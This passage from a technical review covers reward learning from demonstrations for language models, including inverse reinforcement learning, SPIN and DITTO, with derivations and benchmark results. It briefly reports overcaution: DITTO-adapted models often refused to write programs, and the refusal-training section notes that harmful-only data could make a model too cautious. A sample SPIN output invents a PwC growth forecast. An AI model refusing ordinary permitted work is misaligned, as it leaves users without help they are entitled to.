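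Init–Demo and SFT–Demo did worse than no selection, and their scores fell as N grew. Scores would have stayed level if the reward models had measured something unrelated to harmlessness, such as a sign-off, so both were choosing the more harmful responses. Different writing styles alone don't explain this. One possible explanation is the reversal described in the previous section, where good behaviour looks untypical of demonstrations once the policy has overtaken the demonstrator. The SFT model did outscore the demonstrations here, although the authors note that GPT-4 refused to answer some of the harmful test prompts. The reversal would also affect Init–Demo, because its score includes the SFT–Demo term. Alternatively, some habit of GPT-4's may have happened to go with less harmless answers from GPT-2.

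In another test, GPT-4 compared responses chosen by Init–SFT with responses chosen by the preference reward model and with ordinary SFT responses. It judged each pair in both orders, and a response won only if GPT-4 picked it both times.

| Init–SFT selection against | Task | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | Harmlessness | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Preference reward model | Helpfulness | 32% | 30% | 38% |
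| SFT without selection | Harmlessness | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| SFT without selection | Helpfulness | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The demonstration reward model was clearly better on harmlessness and somewhat worse on helpfulness. Its 93% win rate against plain SFT is less impressive given that selection with the preference reward model won 94% of the time in the same comparison. Sun and van der Schaar describe this as a stress test at a divergence of about 10 from the SFT model. Reaching that divergence would take about 60,000 samples per prompt, but the running times in their appendix are for 1,000 samples, which gives a divergence of 5.9.

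Two features of the design favour the demonstration reward model. First, GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so any bias toward its own style would help a reward learned from that style. The public reward model that scored harmlessness had no such link to GPT-4, and it also scored Init–SFT higher. Second, the Init–SFT classifier was trained on responses from the same model whose candidates it ranked, whereas the human labels compared responses from other models. A developer who paid for new labels on the SFT model's own outputs might get a stronger preference reward model than the one in this test.

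All these results come from best-of-N selection. Sun and van der Schaar's algorithm also allows PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and they state in an appendix that the learned reward outperforms the other approaches whichever method optimizes the policy. The best-of-N results are weak evidence for that claim, because selection can only choose among responses the SFT model already writes, while reinforcement learning can produce responses unlike any in the classifier's training data. The models are also small and old. The larger has two billion parameters, a limit Sun and van der Schaar attribute to their hardware. A more capable model might copy more of GPT-4's style during SFT and so leave fewer cues for Init–SFT to remove.

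Demonstrations paired with model responses can still be useful for training a policy directly, but the evidence is mixed. In Sun and van der Schaar's experiments, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on pairs of demonstrations and initial-model responses worked better on both tasks than DPO on the human preference pairs. Wiliński and colleagues applied DPO to similar pairs with Qwen2.5-3B, using 4,000 demonstrations and saved model responses as the rejected responses. The resulting policy won only 46.9% of decided comparisons with the original model, while SFT alone on the same demonstrations won 79.0%. DPO starting from the SFT model won 82.0%.

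### Negatives that are too easy or too close

The three pairings also differ in how hard the negatives are to tell from the positives. Under the pairwise loss, a pair whose demonstration scores $\delta$ points higher than its negative changes the reward model in proportion to $1-\sigma(\delta)$. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.002 at a gap of 6, so pairs that the model already separates easily have almost no effect on further training.

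Suppose the negatives are rude letters from a very weak model. The reward model soon learns to check tone, which makes the loss so low that further training teaches it little about advice. Tone is part of quality, so it is not a source cue, but a reward for politeness can't rank the policy's letters if they are all polite.

The opposite problem appears when the negatives are nearly as good as the demonstrations. The SFT–Demo signal about advice fades as the SFT model catches up with the demonstrator, but the difference for the turn of phrase stays at 4.39. The reward model can then lower its loss only by using source cues.

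It helps if negatives are close in style to the demonstrations, because habits the two share cancel out of the score. As training goes on, some methods search the outputs of the current policy or its earlier versions for negatives that have the demonstrator's style but lower quality. Others prepare a fixed set before training.

### Outputs of weaker models

One fixed source of negatives is a weaker model from the same family. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, generated responses with Meta's LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, giving each between one and five example conversations in its prompt. They ranked the responses on the assumption that larger models with more and better examples generally write better answers. They always ranked the 30-billion-parameter model with their own three examples first and the 7-billion-parameter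 model with a single example last.

The rule is often wrong for a particular pair. Kim and colleagues found that this noise made reward-model training unstable, so they filtered the pairs. They dropped responses with phrases such as "I don't know", and they filtered by length to remove failed generations without teaching the reward model that longer is always better. They also kept a pair only if another reward model ranked its two responses the same way. That model had been trained on 20,000 pairs of answers from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site whose users vote on answers, so the method did use some human preferences. About 13,000 pairs remained from 10,000 prompts.

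The resulting reward model picked the better response in 76.0% of 221 comparisons on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Kim and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO on this reward. Human judges preferred the PPO-trained policy to its SFT starting point in 37.5% of comparisons, called 36.3% ties, and preferred the starting point in the remaining comparisons, about 26%. Accuracy on a test of truthfulness rose from 31.5% to 38.0%, but accuracy on the honesty part of the first test fell from 65.6% to 62.3%.

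As in Init–SFT, using one model family removes many differences in style, but not all of them, because the example conversations also shape the style. These were written to get longer and more faithful answers, so length and format could still reveal which model had written a response. The quality gap is also fixed when the pairs are made. Once a policy writes better than the 30-billion-parameter model did, none of the pairs shows what further improvement would look like.

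### Corrupted demonstrations

Another way to get negatives in the demonstrator's style is to damage the demonstrations. A developer could keep the letter to the professor, with its sign-off and turns of phrase, and change only the advice. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with worked solutions. For school arithmetic, they flipped plus and minus signs, shifted numbers by small random amounts, or swapped the final answer with an earlier number. For medical and general science questions, they had ChatGPT write plausible reasoning leading to each wrong option.

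They also changed the labelling of the policy's own solutions, counting each as positive if its final answer matched the demonstration's and negative if it didn't. Both classes then contained policy text and expert text, so authorship alone could no longer separate them.

Fanconi and colleagues tested each change on arithmetic with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They measured ranking by the probability that a correct solution scores higher than an incorrect one, and random scoring would give 50%.

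| Training texts for the reward model | Correct ranked above incorrect | Gain from selection | Accuracy of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations against all policy outputs | 62% | 4 points | 31% |
| Policy outputs sorted by final answer | 77% | 8 points | 56% |
| The same, with corrupted demonstrations | 78–85% | 10–18 points | 56–58% |

The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 with the plain split to 0.47 with answer matching and 0.54 with the corruptions added, while the correlation between reward and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. This is good evidence that the reward model trained on the plain split had rewarded style. Most of the improvement in the trained policy came from answer matching, though, and the corruptions mainly helped the reward model rank solutions.

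Answer matching also carries over least well to other tasks. Sun and van der Schaar describe their method as free of verifiers, but if the demonstrations are correct, comparing final answers with them works much like checking against an answer key. A letter to a professor has no final answer to compare, though corruption would still work because a language model could rewrite the letter with worse advice.

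A reward model trained with corrupted text as negatives may learn to detect the corruption and miss the mistakes that models actually make. Changing one number in a sum creates an immediate contradiction, but a solution that misreads the question can be consistent throughout. Fanconi and colleagues report that their reward could locate an error to within seven tokens in up to 86.1% of cases, against 56% by chance, but they created those errors by swapping operators and corrupting numbers, much as they had in training. The gains from selection are stronger evidence because the reward model had to find mistakes that the policy itself had made.

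## Reward and policy trained in turns on demonstrations alone

Negatives prepared before training stop being useful once the policy generates better responses than their source did. Li and colleagues (2024) and Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore generate negatives with the current policy. The two papers share authors and develop one method, which fits a reward to the demonstrations, trains the policy on it, collects fresh responses from the new policy, and repeats. Both start from maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that best explains the demonstrations.

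### The two-level problem

SFT looks for the policy that makes the demonstrations most likely. Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward instead, and judges each candidate by the policy it would produce:

$$\max_\phi\; \ell(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{demo}}}\big[\log \pi^*_\phi(y\mid x)\big],$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*_\phi=\arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

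The second line is ordinary KL-regularized reinforcement learning for a given reward. The first line adjusts the reward so that the resulting policy gives the demonstrations the highest probability. A reward for rudeness does badly by this measure because its optimal policy would almost never write the polite letter to the professor.

If the reward can be any function, training the reward and policy in turns produces the same policy as SFT, because the SFT policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. The two methods produce different policies only because real rewards are limited by a bounded range, a network of finite size, or training that stops early.

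### The gradient

Problems with one optimization inside another are usually expensive, because the outer step has to account for how the inner solution shifts. Here the closed form of the optimal policy removes the difficulty. Taking its logarithm gives

$$\log\pi^*_\phi(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z_\phi(x),\qquad Z_\phi(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y')/\beta}.$$

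The first term doesn't depend on $\phi$. Differentiating the last one gives

$$\nabla_\phi\log Z_\phi(x)=\frac1\beta\sum_{y'}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y')/\beta}}{Z_\phi(x)}\,\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big],$$

because the fraction is the optimal policy itself. The whole gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\phi\,\ell(\phi)=\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{demo}}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y'\sim\pi^*_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

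Each reward update raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the policy's own responses. Under the derivation, those responses must come from the policy that is optimal for the current reward, so they should be sampled from the latest policy.

In the earlier example, three responses are equally likely and one of them is the demonstration. With $\beta=1$ and all rewards at zero, the gradient is $+2/3$ for the demonstrated response and $-1/3$ for each of the others. The optimal policy produces the demonstrated response 58% of the time after one step of size 1, 72% after two steps, and 80% after three. Further steps keep raising this probability toward 100%, where SFT also ends up, so the 79% given earlier depends entirely on the cap that Li and colleagues put on the rewards.

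As in this example, real data sets have one demonstration for most prompts, but a reward network shares its weights across prompts and can't treat each response separately. Suppose it can only add a fixed bonus $w$ for good advice, and that the reference model gives good advice in 50% of its letters and the demonstrator in 80%. The gradient is then 0.8 minus the policy's current share of good advice. It reaches zero when the policy also gives good advice 80% of the time, which happens at $w=1.39$. In general, a reward that is a weighted sum of features stops changing when each feature appears as often, on average, in the policy's responses as in the demonstrations. A sign-off is also a feature, so the same procedure would give "Kind regards" its full bonus of 5.89.

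### Taking turns

In practice nobody can compute the optimal policy for every small change in the reward. Li and colleagues show that the two-level problem is equivalent to a contest,

$$\max_\phi\,\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')}{\beta}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big],$$

with $y$ a demonstration and $y'$ a response from $\pi$. The reward tries to widen the gap between the two kinds of text, and the policy tries to close it without straying far from the reference model. This suggests an algorithm that takes turns. The policy first writes responses to the prompts in the demonstration set. Developers then update the reward $K$ times on pairs of demonstrations and these responses, train the policy on the new reward, and start again, for $T$ rounds in all.

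Li and colleagues prove that this procedure approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Their bound on the smallest expected squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{TK}+1/T$. They concede that the theory doesn't establish which policy the procedure converges to. Their experiment with a separate reward model also used only one round, because generating text and training two models takes a lot of computation. The reward was in effect frozen in that run. With $T=1$, the second term of the bound doesn't shrink however long the reward trains, so the bound doesn't show that the run approached a stationary point.

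Zeng, Liu and colleagues prove that, for a reward chosen in advance, the objective measured on a finite set of demonstrations differs from the true objective by at most an amount that falls with the square root of the number of demonstrations. This bound does not cover a reward fitted to those same demonstrations, which can do much better on them than on new ones.

### From the likelihood gradient to the Bradley–Terry loss

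The 2025 algorithm still trains the reward and policy in turns but changes the reward step. Zeng, Liu and colleagues minimize the Bradley–Terry loss on synthetic pairs of demonstrations and the current policy's responses. On each pair, this loss follows the same difference of gradients, but multiplied by the factor $1-\sigma(\delta)$ from the previous section, which shrinks as the demonstration's reward lead $\delta$ grows. Training therefore starts in the same direction as the likelihood gradient and slows down once the reward separates the pairs well. The likelihood gradient lacks this factor, so while the policy is held fixed, the reward can keep improving the objective by widening the gap without limit. Zeng, Viano and colleagues give this as the reason for choosing a different loss.

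The two versions also lead to different rewards. Under the likelihood gradient, the bonus for good advice rises to 1.39 and stays there because the gradient is then zero. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the best reward depends on which policy generated the negatives. In the first round, the policy gives good advice half the time, and the ideal bonus is again 1.39. Training on that reward with $\beta=1$ brings the policy to 80%. In the second round, the policy gives good advice as often as the demonstrator, so the ideal bonus is zero. A policy trained from the reference model on that reward would go back to 50%, and the third round would repeat the first.

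If carried out exactly, the 2025 algorithm would therefore oscillate without converging. Actual training is far from exact. Zeng, Liu and colleagues fit each reward for one pass over the data, and in their dialogue experiment each round starts from the previous round's policy, so the policy can keep what it has learned after the reward for it has weakened. But the last round's reward model mostly reflects the remaining differences between the demonstrator and a late policy. A developer who wants to reuse the reward on a fresh model may do better with one from an earlier round, or with the sum of several rounds' rewards.

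### Experiments with one-billion-parameter models

Both groups first worked with Pythia, a family of small open models. Li and colleagues took HH-RLHF, the collection of labelled conversations that Sun and van der Schaar also used, and kept only the preferred response from each pair as a demonstration. When tested on unseen pairs, the policy trained with a learned reward assigned more probability to the preferred responses than to the rejected ones. The SFT policy assigned more to the rejected responses, although it had trained on the same demonstrations. SFT can make a bad response more likely along with a good one that resembles it.

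A second test started with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, already fine-tuned on 160,000 preferred responses, and continued training on 10,000 of the best. Training with a learned one-billion-parameter reward model gave higher average scores than further SFT on the same 10,000 responses. A public seven-billion-parameter reward model both selected those responses and supplied the scores. The result is therefore good evidence that the learned reward helped the policy produce responses that the public model scores highly, but weaker evidence that people would prefer them.

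Zeng, Liu and colleagues used a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to write 10,000 summaries of posts in the TL;DR data set, then trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on these demonstrations by SFT. In each later round, they fitted a one-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of summaries, one from the large model and one from the small model, and then trained the small model with PPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the small model's summaries beat the large model's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% after the final round.

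The learned reward also improved from round to round at predicting human choices between summaries it had not been trained on. This accuracy would have had little reason to rise if the reward had learned only to recognize the large model's style, so some of what it learned was about quality.

These demonstrations were unusually suitable, though. The large model that wrote them had been trained with reinforcement learning on human preference labels, so the demonstrations still depended on those labels indirectly. Because that training was KL-regularized, the assumption of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator was also nearly true. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would recover a reward from summaries written by people, who haven't been trained this way.

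### A reward model that ranks reasoning well and safety badly

The larger experiment used UltraChat, a public set of dialogues. Zeng, Liu and colleagues started both the policy and the reward model from a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained with SFT. In each round, they fitted the reward model, sampled 32 responses to each prompt from the policy, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and trained the policy on these pairs with DPO.

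They then tested the reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. A reward model is correct on a pair if it scores the better response higher, and random scores would be correct half the time.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.3% | 50.1% | 62.2% | 74.1% | 55.9% |
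| After round 1 | 83.4% | 58.6% | 50.2% | 81.7% | 68.4% |
| After round 2 | 79.6% | 62.7% | 48.9% | 87.9% | 69.8% |
| Self-play fine-tuning, two rounds | 22.4% | 52.1% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 38.9% |

The last row shows results for the implicit reward of self-play fine-tuning, a related method that trains only a policy. A separate reward model did far better on the same kind of data.

The first round added 12.5 points to the average, and the second added 1.3. The second round made the reward better at hard chat and reasoning but worse at ordinary chat. This may be because fresh negatives shift the reward from obvious features towards subtler ones, which would also explain the loss on easy pairs. With only two rounds and one run, the pattern could also be chance.

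The policy's average on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.3 in the first round and to 6.6 in the second. Its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 60.0% to 62.8%, although its score on one of them, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from 59.7% to 58.1%.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues compared their reward model with its starting point and with self-play, but not with a seven-billion-parameter model fitted to preference labels. Its average of 69.8% therefore shows that demonstrations alone can teach a usable ranking, but not how many points a developer loses by having no labels. The difference probably varies by category. In Sun and van der Schaar's direct comparison, the demonstration reward did better on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness. In the UltraChat experiment, safety was the weak point, with accuracy falling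 from 62.2% to slightly below chance.

### Why chat demonstrations teach little about refusal

The safety pairs in RewardBench largely test whether a reward model prefers a refusal in response to a dangerous request. Zeng, Liu and colleagues do not explain the fall, but it may be due to the likelihood gradient, which increases the reward for a feature only if that feature is more common in the demonstrations than in the policy's responses. Good demonstrators hardly ever refuse in ordinary conversation.

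Suppose 1% of the prompts are dangerous, and the demonstrator refuses 95% of these while the policy refuses only 60%. On the other 99%, the demonstrator wrongly refuses 0.5% of the time and the policy 2%. Over the whole data set, 1.4% of the demonstrations are refusals, compared with 2.6% of the policy's responses. A reward with a single weight for refusing would therefore learn to penalize it, even on dangerous prompts, where the policy already refuses too rarely. A large network can make the weight depend on the prompt, but only the 1% of pairs with dangerous prompts would train it to reward refusals.

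A different set of prompts could correct the weight, even with the same demonstrator. If half the prompts were dangerous, refusals would make up 48% of the demonstrations and 31% of the policy's responses, and the weight would become positive. Adding ordinary chat prompts would not change the proportions.

### Separate rewards for seven kinds of harm

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, applied this approach using only harmful prompts. They sorted these into seven categories: insults, discrimination, crime, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics. Each category has 1,000 prompts, so that common kinds of harm don't crowd out rare ones. Using Li and colleagues' formulation, they fitted a separate reward model for each category, with refusals as demonstrations and the model's ordinary responses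 as negatives. They then froze these reward models and used them to train the policy with GRPO.

Cheng and colleagues got the demonstrations from the language model itself, not from people or a stronger model. They asked it why it had refused a request and told it to reason in steps of at most five words before giving its final refusal. For a request for help with robbing a store, the steps mention harm to others and legal consequences. This method costs little and removes the difference in style between two models, but it adds a strong source cue, because a string of notes this short looks nothing like an ordinary reply. Some of the demonstrations are poor. In response to the claim that rural children are less intelligent than city children, for example, the model cites a "language barrier" as its reason for refusing.

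Their second idea, dynamic reward scaling, changes how much each prompt counts. After GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, Cheng and colleagues multiply the result by two weights. To compute the first, they split the demonstration and the policy's response into short sentences and use a text encoder to match each demonstration sentence with the closest response sentence. The weight is $\sigma(\delta)/\sigma(\bar\delta)$, where $\delta$ is one minus the average similarity of these matches and $\bar\delta$ is the mean of $\delta$ over the category. This gives more weight to prompts on which the policy's response still differs greatly from the demonstration. The second weight compares the average reward gap between demonstrations and responses before and after removing outliers, and is the same for every prompt in a category.

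The method was tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B. StrongReject measures how well a model resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick it into answering harmful requests. The best score is 1. The WildChat columns give the share of highly toxic prompts, taken from real conversations, that the model refused.

| Training | StrongReject, Llama | WildChat, Llama | StrongReject, Qwen | WildChat, Qwen |
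|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 47.9% | 0.38 | 47.5% |
| SFT | 0.47 | 50.7% | 0.50 | 58.5% |
| GRPO on preference data | 0.81 | 55.6% | 0.52 | 56.1% |
| GRPO with demonstration rewards | 0.89 | 67.5% | 0.60 | 72.0% |
| The same with dynamic scaling | 0.94 | 74.2% | 0.88 | 81.5% |

Replacing the preference data with demonstration rewards improved all four numbers. Some of the improvement may come from training only on harmful requests rather than from the type of reward, since the preference data also covered general helpfulness. Accuracy on school arithmetic didn't fall. For Llama, the full method raised it from 85.6% to 88.1%, whereas SFT lowered it to 72.0%.

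Dynamic scaling helped Llama a little and Qwen a great deal, although its weights are close to 1. If the average difference $\bar\delta$ is 0.4, a prompt with a difference of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.88 and one with a difference of 0.7 gets 1.12. The second weight also stays close to 1 unless outliers dominate a category. Adjustments of this size seem too small to explain the rise in Qwen's StrongReject score from 0.60 to 0.88, and another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result. Using a separate reward model for each category mattered less. A single reward model for all seven categories brought Llama to 0.92 and took about 100 GPU-hours, compared with 120 for the seven separate models.

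Cheng and colleagues also compared their reward models with two existing ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model had to score a prepared refusal above the language model's own reply. Their models were correct 91% of the time, compared with averages of about 81% and 84% for the other two. But the test pairs were built the same way as the training pairs, including the five-word notes, so a reward model that recognized only the format would also have done well. The gains on StrongReject and WildChat are better evidence, because the policy had to refuse new requests there.

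Those tests give no credit for answering a harmless question that sounds dangerous. Cheng and colleagues used XSTest, a benchmark for detecting exaggerated caution, but they reported only how often the model refused and counted more refusals as better. Their training data could make the model too cautious, because every prompt is harmful and every demonstration is a refusal. The reward can therefore fit the data without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Ordinary chat data have the opposite problem, since they give the reward little basis for favouring refusals. Training on a mix of dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, would force the reward to depend on the prompt.

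## Self-play fine-tuning and rewards implicit in the policy

All the methods so far train a second network to score the policy's responses. Chen, Deng and colleagues showed in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* that the policy can both generate and score responses. Their method, SPIN, trains the policy directly on pairs made of a demonstration and a response from the policy's previous version.

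### A reward made of two probabilities

Take a reward $f$ and let the policy from the last round, $\pi_t$, serve as the reference model. Solving the closed form of the best policy $\pi$ for the reward gives

$$f(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the pairwise loss subtracts one reward from the other. Every policy is thus the best policy for some reward, and one can search over policies instead of rewards. With $y$ a demonstration and $y'$ a response from $\pi_t$, the loss becomes

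$$L_{\mathrm{SPIN}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The model that minimizes this loss defines a reward and is already the best policy for it, so no reinforcement learning step is needed. Zeng, Viano and colleagues note the resemblance to DPO. The main difference in practice is that SPIN needs no preference labels and replaces both the losing responses and the reference model each round.

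### One round of training

At the start of a round, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_t$, so both logarithms are zero and each pair adds $\log 2=0.69$ to the loss. Training then makes the demonstrated letter to the professor more likely and the policy's own letter less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward gap of 2 requires the ratio of the two probabilities to shift by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. Spread evenly over two letters of 100 tokens each, this shift changes the probability of each token by only about 10%. The new policy then generates new letters for the next round.

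Li and colleagues arrived at nearly the same algorithm from maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. When they put the implicit reward into their likelihood gradient, they got

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big],\qquad y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x).$$

SPIN is the special case in which the policy writes all its responses at the start of a round.

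This formula also shows how close SPIN is to SFT. A policy's probabilities add up to one, so the second term averages to zero over the policy's own fresh responses, leaving the SFT gradient. SPIN's first step in each round therefore points, on average, in the same direction as SFT. The two methods differ only later in the round, when the stored responses no longer match what the policy would now write. Sampling more often barely helped Li and colleagues on a seven-billion-parameter model. Their best average was 61.03%, compared with 61.02% for two rounds of SPIN.

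### Results from 2024

Chen and colleagues started with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained with SFT on UltraChat. They used 50,000 of the same demonstrations, and from the second round on, they also kept the previous round's pairs. The average in this table covers six tests of knowledge and reasoning, including the two shown separately.

| Training | Average | School arithmetic | Truthfulness | MT-Bench |
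|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.1% | 26.8% | 43.7% | 5.94 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.8% | 35.1% | 49.2% | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.1% | 35.8% | 55.2% | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 63.0% | 38.1% | 54.9% | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.2% | 39.0% | 54.9% | – |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.2% | 25.9% | 44.4% | – |
| DPO on 62,000 preference pairs | 61.3% | 33.4% | 55.2% | – |

More SFT on the same data made the model slightly worse, while SPIN gained 5 points, over half of them in the first round. Training longer on the first round's pairs did not match the second round's result, so the fresh responses mattered. SPIN also beat DPO trained on pairs that GPT-4 had judged. But applying DPO after SPIN raised the average to 64.1%, so the model still learned something from those preference pairs that it had not learned from the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues call their demonstrations human-annotated,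 but OpenAI's models wrote UltraChat, so the experiment is better evidence about imitating a stronger model than about imitating people.

In one sample output, the policy imitates the demonstrator's opening line better than the demonstrator's caution. Asked how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compares with nearby towns, the demonstrator admits to having no current data and suggests where to look. After three rounds, the policy's response begins with the same admission, but then quotes a growth forecast of 2.3% a year from a report it attributes to the accounting firm PwC.

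### Where training stops, and where it may not

Once the policy's outputs have the same distribution as the demonstrations, leaving the policy unchanged minimizes the loss. Given any two texts, one a demonstration and the other an output, either is then equally likely to be the demonstration, so the loss is lowest when they get equal rewards, as they do if the policy stays the same. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the performance SPIN can reach, since the demonstrations are a fixed target.

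Reaching that point is another matter. Chen and colleagues derive the ideal outcome of a round as

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{demo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Each round thus multiplies the remaining log ratio between policy and demonstrator by $1-1/\beta$, up to a constant per prompt. With $\beta=1$, the policy matches the demonstrator after one round, and with $\beta=5$, 80% of the gap remains. Below $\beta=0.5$, each round overshoots by more than the original gap. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in the early rounds, which gives a factor of −9. If the policy gives good advice in 50% of its letters and the demonstrator in 80%, an exact first round would produce bad advice about once in a million letters, and an exact second round would produce almost only bad advice. SPIN works at this setting because a low learning rate and two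 passes over the data leave the policy far from the exact solution. Chen and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 5 for the last round.

Later experiments did run into instability. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied SPIN to Mistral-7B with 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations. The average on ten tests rose from 48.4% to 49.3% in the third round, then fell to 48.6% by the fifth. They blame a vanishing objective: if the policy's response is identical to the demonstration, the loss is $\log 2$ whatever the policy does. But long responses rarely match word for word, and when only the distributions match, the loss is still lowest if the policy stays unchanged. Overshooting is another possible cause, as is memorization, because with a single pair per prompt the policy can keep lowering its loss by learning which text was the demonstration.

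Their remedy, SPACE, replaces the comparison with a separate judgement of each text:

$$L_{\mathrm{SPACE}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)+\log\sigma\left(-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the discriminator's loss with the policy's own log ratio as the logit, so the optimal policy matches the demonstrator whatever the starting point. It also corrects a side effect of SPIN. SPIN's loss depends only on the gap between the log ratios of the demonstration and the policy's own response, so the policy can make both texts less likely as long as its own response falls faster. Wang, Chen and colleagues observed this decline for the demonstrations. With SPACE, the demonstrations became more likely, and the average reached 52.4% after five rounds.

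However, a steadier loss doesn't correct wrong labels. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) applies self-play to spreadsheet formulas. If the demonstration uses the SUM function, SPIN penalizes a formula that adds the same five cells one by one, although both give the same result. *FormulaSPIN* therefore runs the formulas and uses the results to tell real errors from differences in style. This check isn't possible for text that can't be run, such as letters to professors.

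### Ranking successive policies

SPIN needs thousands of demonstrations. DITTO, which Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, designed for adapting a model to one person, needs fewer than ten. It starts with brief SFT on the demonstrations and keeps the resulting model as a fixed reference. The policy then writes several responses to each prompt, trains with DPO, and writes new ones. DITTO saves the outputs of every round and assumes the ranking

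$$\text{demonstrations}\succeq\text{latest outputs}\succeq\dots\succeq\text{first outputs}.$$

In each training batch, 70% of the pairs consist of a demonstration and a response from the latest policy, and 20% consist of a demonstration and a response from an earlier policy. The other 10% consist of responses from two different policies, with the later policy's response ranked higher.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO with Mistral 7B on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors, using seven texts from each. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like the author. In a separate study, 16 participants each gave four demonstration emails, often by editing GPT-4's drafts, and then compared outputs without knowing which method had produced them. The figures are average win rates against the other methods.

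| Method | Known authors, GPT-4 as judge | Participants' emails |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 77.1% | 68.8% |
| SFT | 65.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 58.8% | 51.6% |
| SPIN | 56.8% | – |
| GPT-4 with participants' own prompts | – | 46.9% |

The human judgements matter most, since they come from the people whose preferences DITTO was meant to learn. Personal writing also changes what counts as a source cue. If someone always signs off with "Kind regards", a model writing on their behalf should too. DITTO's success therefore shows that a few demonstrations can teach a style, but gives little evidence about whether they can teach better advice. The adapted models also lost some general skills and often refused to write programs.

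Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the assumption that later policies are better. In their tests, the win rate dropped by 3.4% in the second round before recovering, and training beyond six rounds made the policy worse. Ranking a later output above an earlier one rewards every change between them, so if the policy has learned the right sign-off but lost some good advice, both changes are rewarded.

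DITTO hardly depends on this assumption, though. In tests on the emails and blog posts, removing the comparisons between policies lowered the win rate only from 70.1% to 68.1%. Removing the comparisons of demonstrations with older outputs lowered it to 63.6%, and generating all the losing responses at the start lowered it to 57.3%. Updating the reference model every round, as SPIN does, lowered it the most, to 45.8%. With so few demonstrations, a fixed reference probably limits overfitting, because a moving one lets each round take the policy further from where it began.

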